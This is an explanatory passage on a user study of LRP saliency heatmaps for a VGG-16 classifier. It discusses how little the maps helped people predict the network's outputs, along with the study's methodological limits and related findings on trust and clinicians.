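A map that helps people understand a network should also help them predict what it will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 participants and a VGG-16 network that labels objects in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse. To help them, they were shown 12 similar photographs with the network's results (six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms). Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for these examples. In a separate split, half saw the network's scores for each class.

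Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time (about 8.5 of 14 photographs), compared with 55.1% (about 7.7) for those without (p = 0.045). Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer, so they had a reason to try. The heatmaps made people notice particular features, such as those the maps highlighted, but helped them little in predicting the network's response to a new picture.

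The choice of method may have limited how much the maps helped. Alqaraawi and colleagues used LRP's αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred its detailed contours to the patches produced by another method, LIME. In Sixt and colleagues' tests, which included VGG-16, maps made with this rule hardly changed with the class being explained. A participant trying to learn what makes the network detect a cat needs a map that is specific to cats. DeepLIFT or occlusion might therefore have helped more, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

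The control group saw no heatmaps, so the study also can't separate the effect of the information in the maps from the effect of directing people's attention to parts of a picture. A third group shown random heatmaps would have helped. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews with help from a simpler model. Highlighting words increased people's trust in the model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random.

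Experts' preferences can mislead in a similar way. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly, even though it is insensitive to the class. They also cite a study in which clinicians who saw heatmaps as well as a model's prediction did no better than those who saw only the prediction.
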